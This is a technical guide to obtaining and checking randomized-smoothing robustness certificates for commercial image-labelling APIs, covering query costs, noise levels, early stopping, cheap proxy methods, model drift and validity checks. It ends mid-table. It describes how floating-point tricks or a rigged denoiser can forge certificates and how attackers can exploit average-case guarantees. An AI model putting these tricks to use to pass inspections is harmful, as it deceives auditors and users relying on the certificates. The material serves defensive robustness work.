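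5. Count the picture as a success if the certified label is the same as the label from step 1.

On all four services, both kinds of denoiser did better than the baseline. The denoisers fine-tuned for stability were generally the best, although Salman and colleagues had trained them without any access to the services' models. They report the results as one graph per service, without printed values, and do not rank the services in the text. They offer their certification logs for download, so readers can try to recompute the exact figures.

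Step 5 affects what the graphs labelled "certified accuracy" mean, because Microsoft's script treats the service's own answer to the unaltered picture as the correct one. A picture of an elephant counts as a success if the service and the smoothed version both label it "rhinoceros", but as a failure if the service labels it "elephant" and the smoothed version labels it "tusker". The graphs therefore show how often the smoothed classifier keeps the service's usual answer with a certificate, and are not comparable with the 31% that the same method reached on ImageNet's own labels.

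The sample was also only 100 pictures, so a measured share of 50% could be off by about ten points in either direction. Each graph shows only the stability denoiser that did best of the three on those same pictures, which slightly favours the stability denoisers over the single squared-error denoiser.

An appendix adds results at σ = 0.12 and a comparison of 100 with 1,000 noisy copies. Using 1,000 copies gave larger certified radii, as the theory predicts, but Salman and colleagues tried this on only one of the four services, Azure. They did not test noise above σ = 0.25 on any service. The services have had more than six years to change their models, so the experiment is better evidence that the method can work on an unknown model than of how any current service would perform.

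### From a list of labels to one answer

The simplest rule is to take the first label in each reply, which works even if the customer has no list of the labels that the service can return. It also breaks ties when Amazon gives several labels the same score. But when several labels are right, it can split votes between them.

Suppose an API labels 62 of 100 noisy copies of a picture "elephant", 31 "tusker" and seven something else. With α = 0.001, CERTIFY returns a label only if that label gets at least 66 votes, so it abstains, although 93 of the answers were right. If the customer had decided beforehand to treat "elephant" and "tusker" as one class, the 93 votes would give a certified radius of about 0.22 at σ = 0.25.

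A customer can map the service's labels to their own classes with a fixed table. The program finds the first label in each reply that appears in the table and counts the reply as a vote for that label's class. If no label appears in the table, the reply counts as a vote for "other". If the table includes "elephant" but not "mammal", a reply of "mammal, elephant" counts as "elephant". The mapping depends only on the API's reply, so it becomes part of the base classifier, and the smoothing theorem still applies.

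The customer can find out which labels belong in the table by sending the service a few hundred typical pictures, including denoised copies, because noise may produce labels that never appear for clean pictures. The instructions for hadisalman's code, *Certify online Vision API* (2020), include a way to save the service's replies and certify from them offline. A customer who saves whole replies can try several tables on them without paying for the queries again.

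The table has to be final before the customer counts the votes that go into a certificate. Merging "elephant" and "tusker" after seeing them split 62 to 31 invalidates the stated failure probability. Replies used to design the table are therefore unsuitable for the final certificates.

Broader classes give larger certified radii but weaker guarantees. If every species maps to "animal", the votes will be nearly unanimous, but the certificate will not rule out a change from "elephant" to "dog". The classes should be no finer than the customer's decision requires.

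Tied scores cause the same problem if the service lists the tied labels in a different order from copy to copy. If the tied labels belong to the same class, their order does not matter. Otherwise, the customer can set an order of preference in advance, such as putting the more specific label first.

Some customers only need a yes or no. A moderation team could ask whether the reply contains any label from a "weapon" group with a score of at least 70 out of 100. A label missing from the reply counts as a no. With only two possible answers, it doesn't matter which label comes first, and near-synonyms within the group don't split the vote.

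Multimodal models reply in free text, which would split the vote among many phrasings. The customer can instead ask the model to choose one word from a fixed list, and count refusals and any reply not on the list as "other". The theorem allows randomness in the model's answers, so the guarantee still holds if the same picture gets two different replies. However, each noisy copy has to go into a new conversation, because the model may repeat earlier answers from the same conversation, which would make the votes dependent on each other.

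If the customer needs open-ended descriptions, a second language model could sort them into classes. That model would become part of the base classifier, so its version and instructions would have to stay the same, and each vote would take two calls. Salman and colleagues' experiment covered only labelling services, so it doesn't show how consistently multimodal models would label denoised pictures.

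### Noise level and number of copies

Even a unanimous vote has a limited radius, because the true share could be slightly below 100% and the user could have been lucky. If the true share is p, the chance that all n copies agree is pⁿ. The lower bound used in CERTIFY is the value of p at which this chance equals α:

pⁿ = α, so p = α^(1/n).

Putting this into the radius formula gives the largest radius that n copies can certify:

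R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With 100 copies and α = 0.001, p is about 0.933 and R_max is 1.5σ, or 0.375 at σ = 0.25. The four graphs from the 2020 experiment therefore have to fall to zero by 0.375, however good the denoiser and the service were, and no picture in the main experiment could be certified at 0.5. The Azure run with 1,000 copies could certify radii up to about 0.62.

Voráček points out that this ceiling explains the sharp drop at the end of many published graphs. Every picture with a unanimous vote gets the same radius, so these pictures all drop out at once. The randomized version of the lower bound spreads out their radii. For a unanimous vote, it draws a number w between 0 and 1 and uses (α/w)^(1/n) in place of α^(1/n). If w is 0.5, 100 unanimous votes give a radius of 0.388 instead of 0.375. The gain is small but requires no extra calls. The user has to keep the first draw, since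 redrawing until the radius looks good would make the certificate invalid.

Turning the formula round gives the smallest number of copies that could certify a chosen radius R:

n = ln α / ln Φ(R/σ), rounded up.

At σ = 0.25, certification takes at least 40 copies for a radius of 0.25, 301 for 0.5, 5,114 for 0.75 and about 218,000 for 1.0. Relaxing α from 0.001 to 0.01 only reduces the minimum for a radius of 0.5 from 301 to 201.

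The number of copies needed here depends only on the ratio R/σ, so raising the noise level is a much cheaper way to certify a larger radius than buying more copies. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.0 takes 301 copies instead of 218,000. However, the service then has to label nearly all of the noisier copies consistently after denoising, which is often the harder condition to meet. Lowering σ to 0.12 makes the votes more uniform but limits the radius to 0.18 with 100 copies and 0.30 with 1,000.

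A sensible approach is to decide first which radius matters, then pick two or three noise levels between half that radius and the full radius. For a radius of 0.5, these could be 0.25, 0.35 and 0.5. The 500-picture test for comparing denoisers can also compare these three levels, which takes 1,500 calls. The required vote share falls from 97.7% at σ = 0.25 to about 92% at 0.35 and 84% at 0.5, so a higher noise level may lead to more certificates even if its score is somewhat lower.

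With the minimum of 301 copies, a single different label brings the radius below 0.5. With 1,000 copies, up to nine labels may differ, and with 10,000 about 180 may. A picture whose true share is 99% would miss that radius about half the time with 1,000 copies and almost never with 10,000. A picture whose true share is 97% should miss it with any number of copies, because its real radius is below 0.5.

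### What a certificate costs

Prices and rate limits differ between services and contracts. The table uses a price of one dollar per 1,000 calls and a limit of ten calls per second, so a customer can scale the figures to an actual offer. It leaves out the copies for the initial guess, which add 20 calls in the example commands for the 2020 experiment and 100 in Cohen and colleagues' settings.

| Noisy copies | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 | Cost per picture | Time per picture |
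|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.375 | $0.10 | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | $1 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | $10 | 17 minutes |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | $100 | 2.8 hours |

Each tenfold increase in cost adds less to the radius than the one before. The first adds 0.24, the second 0.18 and the third 0.15.

In *Black-box Smoothing*, Salman and colleagues say they used only 100 copies of each picture for budget reasons. Each picture took 121 calls: 100 for the copies, 20 for the guess and one for the unaltered picture. Testing four services in five set-ups on 100 pictures each took about 242,000 calls, or $242 at the assumed price. With 100,000 copies per picture, as is common in research on open models, the experiment would have cost about $200,000.

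Even the cheapest row may be too expensive for regular use. A site that receives a million pictures a month would pay $1,000 a month for ordinary labels, $100,000 for votes over 100 copies of each picture and $1 million for certificates based on 1,000 copies of each.

The customer does not have to certify every picture, because certification only measures the smoothed classifier's robustness. A customer can certify a few hundred labelled test pictures to estimate the certified accuracy, and then run only PREDICT, the cheaper voting procedure, on the pictures that arrive. With α = 0.001, PREDICT can return a label after as few as 11 copies if they all get the same label, because the chance of 11 coin tosses all matching is 2/2,048, just under 0.1%. That costs about one cent per picture. But if even one of the 11 copies gets a different label, PREDICT abstains, and it never gives the customer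 a radius for the individual picture.

Customers could also reserve the vote for pictures where a wrong label would be harmful, such as those from new accounts. The other pictures would then have no guarantee, so this makes sense only if attackers can't easily get their pictures into the unprotected group.

A provider that ran the denoiser and the vote itself would pay for computing time instead of the list price, and could process the noisy copies in large batches without a rate limit.

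### Stopping early

Using a fixed number of copies is wasteful when the customer only wants to know whether the radius reaches a chosen size. Voráček notes that the first ten of 100,000 copies may be enough to show that a picture will fail.

The simplest way to save queries is to stop once certification is impossible, which needs no new statistics. Suppose the customer has fixed n at 1,000 and wants a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25. At most nine copies may differ from the guessed label, so the customer can stop and abstain as soon as the tenth does. If the guessed label's true share is 80%, this happens after about 50 copies. The decision is the same as it would be with all 1,000 copies, so α does not change. If a third of the pictures were unanimous and the rest had shares of 80%, the average would fall from 1,000 calls per picture to about 370.

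This does not help with pictures that pass, because the customer still has to finish the count. Voráček's confidence sequences, which divide α among several checks, allow early stopping in both cases because they bound the true share from both above and below. The customer stops with a certificate when the lower bound rises above the required share, 97.7% in this example, and abstains when the upper bound falls below it.

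The version that checks after 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on votes certifies a picture at 512 copies if all the votes agree. Fixing n at 301 takes fewer copies, but a single differing vote then prevents certification, whereas the version with repeated checks can continue to 1,024 copies and beyond.

The number of copies needed depends on how close the true share is to the required one. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the copies, so a picture whose true share almost equals the required one could need more copies than any budget allows. The customer should therefore set a maximum and abstain when the count reaches it. Abstaining early never produces a false certificate, so the customer can give up on a picture for any reason, including cost.

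The customer can also choose n separately for each picture. The copies that CERTIFY uses for its initial guess also indicate how close the vote will be. If all 20 agree, the customer might plan 500 new copies. If 18 agree, the customer might plan none, since a share near 90% is too low for a radius of 0.5. The certificate remains valid because the customer fixes n before drawing the copies that count towards the bound.

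The savings are smaller if the customer wants the largest possible radius for every picture, because extra copies nearly always increase it. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on CIFAR-10 against a fixed budget of 10,000 copies. A method that chose n for each picture, following Seferis and colleagues, used 5,883 copies on average, and an early-stopping method inspired by Voráček used 7,281.

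Early stopping adds waiting time because the customer needs some replies before deciding whether to send more copies, whereas a fixed number can be sent as fast as the rate limit allows. Sending copies in batches of 20 or 50 is a reasonable compromise.

### Replacing most of the votes with a cheap prediction

Two proposals from 2026 reduce the cost further by giving up guarantees for individual pictures. Both use a cheap predictor to judge whether a picture is robust. They compare its predictions with real certificates on calibration pictures, then make it conservative enough that it is rarely wrong on average.

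*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes a method called ProxC. For a chosen radius, it works as follows:

1. Collect 200 to 500 unaltered pictures typical of those that will arrive later. They need no labels.
2. Try to certify each one in the usual way, with 2,000 noisy copies.
3. Add noise to one more copy of each picture and note the classifier's confidence score. Set a threshold that few of the pictures without a certificate exceed.
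4. For a new picture, take the label from a vote over 50 noisy copies. Then send one further noisy copy, and approve the picture if its score is above the threshold.

A new picture takes 51 calls instead of 2,000. The table shows the results on ImageNet for a ResNet-50 trained on noise, with σ = 0.5. The second and third columns give the share of pictures that each method certified or approved, whether or not the label was right.

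| Radius | Ordinary certificates, 2,000 calls | ProxC, 51 calls | Wrongly approved by ProxC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.25% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.26% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | – | – |

A diffusion denoiser in front of an unmodified classifier, the set-up closest to an API, gave a similar result. At a radius of 0.5, ordinary certificates covered 68.4% of images and ProxC approved 37.5%.

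ProxC loses so much at larger radii because it has to allow for altered pictures. To keep wrong approvals below 5% when an attacker can move each picture by R, the rate on the unaltered calibration pictures has to be below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − R/σ). That limit is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.41% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. The calculation also adds one imaginary wrong approval as a safety margin, so with 500 calibration pictures the calculated rate can't be lower than 1 in 501, or 0.2%. Meeting the limit at a radius of 0.75 would take about 1,200 calibration pictures.

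A variant uses up to 20,000 noisy copies per calibration picture to estimate the approval rates more precisely. With the diffusion denoiser, it approved 49.8% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 38.9% at 0.75. Its calibration would take at least 4 to 10 million calls, or $4,000 to $10,000 at the assumed price. The basic version needs 400,000 to 1 million calls, and the customer saves that many after certifying a few hundred pictures.

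The customer can also run the full certificate on the pictures that ProxC rejects. At a radius of 0.14, this covered 72.4% of pictures with an average of 829 calls per picture. The saving shrinks as the radius grows, because ProxC rejects more pictures.

ProxC's 5% limit is an average over the pictures that arrive, whereas the failure probability α in CERTIFY applies to each picture. In CERTIFY, the only source of chance is the noise that the customer draws, so even if an attacker picks the picture, the chance of a false certificate for it is at most 0.1%. If pictures of one kind of weapon made up 1% of the total, ProxC could wrongly approve every altered one and still meet its limit. The paper acknowledges that the risk can exceed 5% for rare classes, and assumes that the attacker does not control which pictures arrive.

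That assumption is doubtful in content moderation, where an attacker who finds a picture that ProxC wrongly approves can submit more like it. The 5% limit is also a share of all pictures, not just approved ones. At a radius of 0.5, ProxC approved 29% of pictures, so about one in six approvals could be wrong without exceeding the limit. In the measurements, fewer than one in 100 approvals were wrong, but only the 5% limit is guaranteed.

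ProxC is otherwise well suited to a paid API. It doesn't need the model's weights, and it works with any score that tends to be higher for robust pictures, even if the score is not a probability. If the service leaves out the score for the label in question, the customer can treat it as zero and reject the picture. A company auditing its own photo archive could reasonably accept the average guarantee, but a customer who faces a determined attacker should use ProxC only to decide which pictures to fully certify first.

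The method of Park and colleagues needs no noisy copies of new pictures. They train a second network to predict from a picture how the vote would turn out. Calibration then gives a fixed amount to subtract from each predicted share. If the network predicts 95% and the correction is five percentage points, the radius at σ = 0.25 is the one for 90%, or 0.32.

On four sets of small images, their network certified nearly as many pictures as ordinary smoothing with 10,000 copies, trailing by at most 0.84 percentage points. But both methods were tested at a failure level of 25% instead of the usual 0.1%, so the corrected share may be too high for up to a quarter of pictures.

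An API customer would have trouble using the method of Park and colleagues, because it retrains the last part of a copy of the base classifier, which requires the classifier's weights. The customer could start from an open model instead, but would still need the service's votes on every training picture. For the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, with 10,000 copies each, that is 500 million calls, or $500,000 at the assumed price. Because each training picture costs as much as one ordinary certificate, the method breaks even on CIFAR-10 only after about 50,000 certified pictures.

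The finished network would also be vulnerable to attack. Its calibration covers only new pictures from the same source as the calibration pictures, not pictures altered to mislead the network. Unlike Park and colleagues' guarantee, ProxC explicitly accounts for alterations up to the chosen radius.

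## Checking that the certificate is valid

Valid and false certificates both state a label, a radius and a failure probability. To tell them apart, a checker needs the files sent to the service, its timestamped replies, the noise level, the image size and the planned number of noisy copies.

The theorem requires that one fixed rule labels every noisy copy, that earlier queries do not affect later answers, and that the noise is Gaussian and added to the same image from which the certified distance is measured. The bound on the vote share must also be sound. A remote service can break the first two conditions without the customer noticing. When the others fail, the cause is usually a mistake in the customer's own program.

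### Models that change

A certificate concerns the labels of two pictures, the certified one and an altered one. If the provider replaces the model before the altered picture arrives, the new model labels that picture and the certificate no longer applies.

The output of commercial prediction services often changes over time. In *HAPI* (2022), Chen, Jin and colleagues collected about 1.76 million replies from image, speech and text services between 2020 and 2022. Performance shifted in more than 60% of the 63 pairs of service and test dataset. For image labelling, they sent the same pictures to Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, Everypixel, in October 2020 and February 2022. On COCO, a set of about 123,000 photographs, Everypixel gave the same answer both times for fewer than 30% of the pictures. Its accuracy fell by more than 20%, while Microsoft's rose by 10% and Google's by 1%.

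The Everypixel figure probably overstates the problem for a customer who uses only the first label. The test compared whole sets of labels, so losing one minor label counted as a change. Chen and colleagues suspect that Everypixel's update dropped some low-confidence labels.

An older study, *Losing Confidence in Quality* (Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues, 2019), measured the top label directly by repeatedly querying Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services over 11 months. In one service, which the study does not name, the top label changed for 16.19% of the pictures in a collection of 1,650 and 5.85% of those in a collection of 5,000. Two of the services also changed the capitalisation of their labels, so a program that treats "Elephant" and "elephant" as different votes would have miscounted. The customer can prevent this by converting every label to lower case.

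More recent evidence comes from language-model services, which matter to customers who use multimodal models as classifiers. *KBF* (2026) found that 7 of 28 resold services gave answers statistically inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that providers can cut costs by substituting a smaller model or one with less precise weights. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that the software running a model can change its outputs while the weights stay the same, so a fixed version number does not guarantee consistent outputs. These results do not show how often image labels change, but they are a reason to test a service instead of relying on the model's name.

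Cummaudo and colleagues recommend re-querying a representative set of pictures frequently. For certification, the best test pictures are noisy copies that have already gone through the denoiser, because the votes depend on the service's answers to such copies. A customer could do the following:

1. Save 300 of these copies as files, made from typical pictures, along with the service's replies.
2. Send all 300 again on the same day. If some labels differ, the service answers partly at random, and the share that differs is the normal level of disagreement.
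3. Send the same files every week, and also just before and just after each certification run.
4. If the disagreement rises clearly above the normal level, withdraw the certificates issued since the last good check and certify those pictures again.

At the price assumed earlier of one dollar per 1,000 calls, each 300-call check costs 30 cents. If the service normally gives consistent answers and an update changes 1% of them, the check has a 95% chance of catching the update, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. For services that answer partly at random, *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a formal test for language models that can compare a service's current replies with an earlier sample.

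A small average change can still badly weaken individual certificates. Suppose a picture's lower bound is 99%, which gives a radius of 0.58 at σ = 0.25. If an update changes the answer on 2% of the picture's noisy copies, the guaranteed share falls to 97% and the radius to 0.47. The test set measures only the average change over many pictures, so the customer cannot use it to find out which certificates still hold. Each certificate should therefore include a date and, if the service reports one, the model version.

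### Answers that depend on earlier queries

Random answers alone don't invalidate the certificate. Suppose the service answers "cat" to a noisy copy z with probability s(z), independently each time. In the proof, each point can then be partly "cat". The worst case is still the half-space, because moving any fraction of a point's "cat" share across the cut-off has the same effect as moving a whole point. The votes are still independent draws with the same probability of "cat", as the Clopper-Pearson bound requires.

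Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, allow the classifier to be random but require that its output not depend on previous inputs and outputs. Their counterexample is a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and the other label from then on. Someone who certifies a picture during the first million calls sees a unanimous vote, but the certificate becomes invalid when the label switches.

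The same distinction applies to providers that run two versions of a model. If the provider picks a version at random for each call, with fixed odds, the two versions together act as a single random classifier. If it assigns each customer's session to one version, all 1,000 votes may come from the same version, and the next session may use the other.

Caching, or storing a reply to use again, is harmless if it applies only to identical files, because two noisy copies of a photograph are practically never identical, but it is dangerous if the service also reuses replies for similar pictures. Suppose the classifier labels 60% of all noisy copies "cat", which supports a radius of at most 0.063 at σ = 0.25. If the first copy gets "cat" and the service repeats that answer for the other 999, the customer calculates a radius of 0.616. A provider that looks for attacks might also change its answers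 after a long series of similar pictures, since certification and a query-based attack both produce such a series.

Some kinds of dependence show up in the order of the votes. If the true share of votes for "cat" is 90%, most blocks of 100 votes should contain between 84 and 96 for "cat". Several unanimous blocks followed by one with 55 would suggest that the service changed partway through. A cache that repeats the first answer produces perfectly regular blocks, so detecting it requires a different test. The customer can take a picture with a split vote and send its noisy copies on different days, mixed with other pictures. If the vote is split when the copies are spread out but unanimous when they arrive together, the answers depend on each other.

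Tests like these can reveal dependence, but passing them does not prove independence, because a service may behave differently in situations the customer did not test. The customer can reduce the risk by mixing the copies of many pictures in random order, avoiding shared sessions, and turning off caching where the service allows it. Beyond that, the certificate depends on the provider's assurance that it handles each request separately.

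Rate-limit errors require a fixed rule too. The safest is to resend the same file up to a set number of times, then count a missing answer as a vote against the leading label. Replacing the failed copy with a new one could raise the share for "cat" if the service tends to time out on copies that it would label "dog". Counting missing answers as opposing votes weakens the guarantee only slightly when they are rare.

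### Clipping, rounding, compression and resizing

Anything that happens to a picture after the customer adds the noise is part of the base classifier. If C clips the values, D denoises, E encodes the file and h is the service, the base classifier is

f(z) = h(E(D(C(z)))), where z = x + ε.

This is still a function of z, and the theorem holds for any such function. E can therefore round to 8 bits, compress to JPEG or resize, and the service can do more such processing after it receives the file. These steps can lower accuracy and so reduce the vote share, but they cannot make a certificate false. Microsoft's code for the four services follows this order.

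The proof fails if the program keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 by redrawing the noise until they fit, rather than by clipping them. With redrawing, the noise on a black pixel is always positive, while the noise on a grey pixel can be positive or negative, so the noise is no longer Gaussian with the same distribution around every image, as the proof requires.

If a step P comes before the noise, the customer takes the vote over noisy copies of P(x), and the certified radius R is a distance from P(x). The certificate covers an altered original x + δ only if P(x + δ) is less than R from P(x).

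Rounding pixel values can magnify a small change to an image. Suppose every value in a high-precision 224-by-224 colour image lies almost exactly halfway between two grey levels. An attacker can then make a nearly invisible change that causes every value to round to the next level. After rounding, the original and altered images are about 1.5 apart in the ℓ2 norm. Rounding changes nothing if the image arrives as an 8-bit file. Recompressing an upload as JPEG before adding noise carries a similar risk, because JPEG also rounds. The customer should decode the file once and add the noise directly to those pixel values.

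Resizing has a more predictable effect. If resizing stretches the ℓ2 norm of a change by a factor of at most s, a radius of R on the resized picture guarantees a radius of R/s on the original. The table shows the radius guaranteed on the original when the radius on a 224-by-224 picture is 0.5.

| Resizing before the noise | Largest stretch | Radius on the original |
|---|---|---|
| From 448 by 448, averaging blocks of four pixels | 0.5 | 1.0 |
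| From 448 by 448, keeping one pixel in four | 1 | 0.5 |
| From 112 by 112, repeating each pixel four times | 2 | 0.25 |

If the program resizes an image by keeping only one pixel in four, an attacker can change just that pixel, whereas averaging each block of four means the attacker has to change all four to get the same effect. A certificate is therefore incomplete unless it gives the image size and resizing method along with the radius. It should also state the pixel scale, since a radius of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1 is 127.5 on the scale from 0 to 255.

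### Floating-point errors

Computers store most fractions only approximately, as floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits. Adding noise to a pixel value therefore introduces a tiny rounding error. Voráček and Hein show that this error can reveal which picture the noise was added to.

Their simplest example has one input value and two labels. The classifier subtracts 210/255 from the input, adds it back, and returns label 1 if the result exactly equals the input. In exact arithmetic, it would always return 1. On a computer, the result nearly always equals the input when the input is 210/255 plus noise, but only 46% of the time when it is 0 plus noise. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the usual procedure certifies label 1 within a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, even though the vote at 0, which is only 0.82 away, gives the other label.

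The trick also works on images. Voráček and Hein built a two-class classifier that has a certified accuracy of 100% at a radius of 3 on 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, although each picture has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could use a classifier like this to pass an inspection on a test set it knows in advance. An inspector should therefore choose test pictures the company has not seen.

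A remote service has less opportunity to cheat this way. The rounding errors are around the eighth decimal place, and an 8-bit file removes most of the evidence because it stores values in steps of about 0.004. A downloaded denoiser is a greater risk, because it runs on the customer's computer and receives the unrounded numbers. Microsoft's code rounds after denoising, so the rounding would not stop a malicious denoiser. Rounding the noisy copy to whole grey levels before denoising would be safer.

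Even that does not remove the problem completely. Voráček and Hein estimate that with rounding to steps of about 0.01, some 14% of noisy ImageNet copies contain a value so close to a rounding boundary that a floating-point error could push it across. The program that generates the Gaussian noise also makes small errors. Their solution avoids both by drawing noise in whole grey levels:

1. Write each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255.
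2. Calculate in advance, to high precision, how likely Gaussian noise is to round to each whole number of grey levels.
3. Draw the noise from this table using random 64-bit integers.
4. Add it to the pixel, and cut off the rare values outside a range much wider than 0 to 255.

Adding whole numbers produces no rounding error. The result has the same distribution as exact Gaussian noise followed by rounding, so the rounding counts as part of the base classifier and the theorem applies. For 100,000 copies of a 224-by-224 picture, every number is drawn correctly with probability above 99.9996%.

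On 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, this method changed the certified accuracy of ordinary classifiers by at most 0.4 percentage points, so there is no sign that published certificates are generally wrong. The method mainly protects against a classifier or denoiser that someone designed to obtain false certificates. Drawing fresh noise for 10,000 copies raised the total time for an ImageNet picture from about 9 seconds to 129. An API customer would hardly notice the extra two minutes, since 10,000 calls take 17 minutes at ten calls per second.

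*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) attacked several kinds of certificate by searching for altered inputs just inside the certified radius. The attacks succeeded on up to 23% of inputs for linear classifiers trained on handwritten digits, where a correct certificate would allow none. That figure includes alterations whose size is within the radius as ordinary software calculates it. When the true size had to be within the radius, the highest success rate was 0.16%.

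They also attacked randomized smoothing with its failure probability set to 0.1%, using about 2,100 pictures of the digits 0 and 1. The table gives the share of certified pictures for which they found a different label inside the radius.

| Noise level | 100 copies per vote | 10,000 copies per vote |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| σ = 3 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| σ = 5 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| σ = 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

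These results are weak evidence of rounding failures in smoothing. Jin and colleagues tried 1,000 altered versions of each picture and counted a success if any of them got a different label in a simple majority vote, with no option to abstain. Near the edge of the radius the vote can be close, so some of the 1,000 votes may flip by chance. Using more noisy copies in each vote would make chance flips less likely but would not reduce the rounding error, and the success rates fall sharply with more copies. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the failure probability.

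To fix this, they calculate the radius with interval arithmetic, as bound propagation does for a network's scores, but round each range outwards and report the lower end of the final range. They show that subtracting a small constant instead is unsafe in general, because errors can grow over a long calculation. The smoothing formula takes only a few steps once the votes are counted. Rounding the radius down, for example from 0.323 to 0.32, therefore leaves ample room for errors in that last calculation, but it doesn't account for errors in the noise.

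### Counting the votes

Microsoft's code correctly keeps the N0 copies for the initial guess separate from the N copies for the bound. By default, the certification script sets N0 to 100 and N to 1,000. The code uses a statistics library to compute a two-sided interval with a total error of 2α and keeps only the lower end, which gives the required one-sided error of α.

When the code works from saved replies, it uses the first N0 for the guess and the rest for the count. However, it divides the votes by the N that the user enters, not by the number of replies it counted. Suppose the file holds 120 replies, 20 for the guess and 100 for the count, but the user enters N0 = 10 and N = 100. The code then counts votes from 110 replies and treats 88 votes out of 110 as 88 out of 100. A checker should confirm that the number of saved replies equals N0 + N.

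The code counts empty replies as votes for "None". If the service returns nothing for the unaltered picture and for nearly all of the noisy copies, the script can therefore report "None" as certified and correct. This does not violate the theorem, but it should not count as a success.

Repeated attempts are harder to detect. If someone certifies a picture ten times with fresh noise and keeps the largest radius, the chance of a false certificate can rise from 0.1% to about 1%, because 1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 0.01. Adding noisy copies until the radius looks good also raises this chance, unless the customer divided α among the checks in advance. The checker can compare the number of calls billed by the provider with the number planned. A large unexplained difference may mean someone discarded unfavourable runs.

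The random numbers should be checked too. If ten parallel processes start from the same random seed, they can produce the same 100 noisy copies ten times. A unanimous vote across these 1,000 copies would then appear to support a radius of 0.616 at σ = 0.25, but the 100 distinct copies support only 0.375. Comparing the saved files reveals the duplicates.

The same noise can safely be reused for different pictures in a fixed test set. Voráček and Hein point out that each certificate keeps its failure probability, although failures on different pictures are no longer independent. Reuse is not safe when pictures come from an attacker who might know the noise, because the attacker could design a picture for that particular noise. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes a related attack that tampers with the random-number generator itself. Customers who certify incoming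 pictures should therefore draw new, unpredictable noise for each one.

The same paper warns that when a customer uses a cloud API for prediction and certification, an attacker could remove the customer's noise and replace it. If the customer adds the noise and counts the votes, anything the service does to a single noisy copy is part of the base classifier, so the certificate still holds. If the service also does the certification, the customer has to trust the service's noise and vote count.

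At α = 0.001, even a customer who does everything correctly should allow for up to about ten false certificates among 10,000 pictures. Ten pictures are 0.1% of the total, so they hardly affect certified accuracy. They matter more if the customer relies on individual certificates. If only 500 of the 10,000 pictures received one, ten false certificates would be 2% of those issued.

Reusing noise does not change the expected number of false certificates, but they may then occur together. The chance of more than 20 false certificates among the 10,000 is below 0.2% with independent noise, but this bound is not guaranteed with reused noise.

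To be 99.9% confident that none of the 10,000 certificates is false, the customer can divide the permitted 0.1% chance of error equally among them, using α = 0.001/10,000 = 0.0000001 for each picture. This works even with reused noise, because the chance that at least one certificate is false cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances. At σ = 0.25, the minimum number of copies for a radius of 0.5 rises from 301 to 701, and the largest radius the customer can certify with 1,000 copies falls from 0.616 to about 0.536.

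### Checklist

- **Model:** Do the saved test files still get the same labels as before the certification run, apart from normal random variation?
- **Independence:** Do the votes stay about the same when the copies arrive in a different order or on different days?
- **Missing answers:** Did the customer count every refusal, empty reply and unresolved error?
- **Noise:** Did the customer add fresh Gaussian noise with the stated σ, without duplicates, before clipping or denoising?
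- **Distance:** Does the certificate state the image size and pixel scale, and account for any steps before the noise?
- **Rounding:** Did the customer draw the noise in whole grey levels, or at least round each noisy copy before it reached an untrusted denoiser?
- **Counting:** Did the customer fix N0, N, α and any early checks in advance, and use separate copies for the guess and the bound?
- **Radius:** Does recalculating it from the saved votes give the same number or a larger one?
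- **Many pictures:** Does α apply to each certificate or to the whole set?

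## What a certified radius protects against

A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that number is about 388. If every value changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 norm of the change is about 388 times that amount. Changing every value by one grey level (1/255) therefore gives a norm of about 1.5, and changing every value by 16 grey levels gives about 24.

The largest radius that 100 noisy copies can certify at σ = 0.25 is 0.375. Spread evenly over the whole picture, this covers a change of only a quarter of a grey level per value. An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so an attacker could instead change about 6% of the values by one level each and stay inside the radius.

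### How this compares with real attacks

The attacks on commercial services used much larger changes. Cai and colleagues allowed 12 grey levels per value, and Nie and colleagues allowed 8, 12 or 16. These limits apply to each value separately, and an attack rarely uses the full allowance everywhere. Nie and colleagues also report a normalised ℓ2 size for their changes, which appears to be the root of the mean squared change. Multiplying it by 388 gives the norm on a 224-by-224 picture:

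| Limit per value | Largest possible ℓ2 norm | Norm of the changes they made |
|---|---|---|
| 8 grey levels | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| 12 grey levels | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| 16 grey levels | 24.3 | 16.6 |

The smallest of these changes has a size of 9.6, about 19 times a radius of 0.5, and it fooled the models almost half the time. To certify a radius of 9.6, a customer would need noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 2.5 times the distance from black to white, if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label. Cohen and colleagues' networks already mislabelled more than half of unaltered pictures at σ = 1.

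Better denoisers have narrowed the gap only slightly. A radius of 1.5 covers a change of about one grey level in every pixel value. At that radius, Salman and colleagues certified 4% of ImageNet pictures using a denoiser trained on a surrogate, and the smoothed classifier labelled only 30% of unaltered pictures correctly. Carlini and colleagues raised the certified share to 38% using a diffusion denoiser and a stronger classifier. Their largest radius, 3.0, corresponds to a change of two grey levels.

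The same radius allows larger changes if the attacker alters only part of the picture. The table shows how many grey levels each colour value in the altered area can move:

| Altered area | Radius 0.375 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 2.0 |
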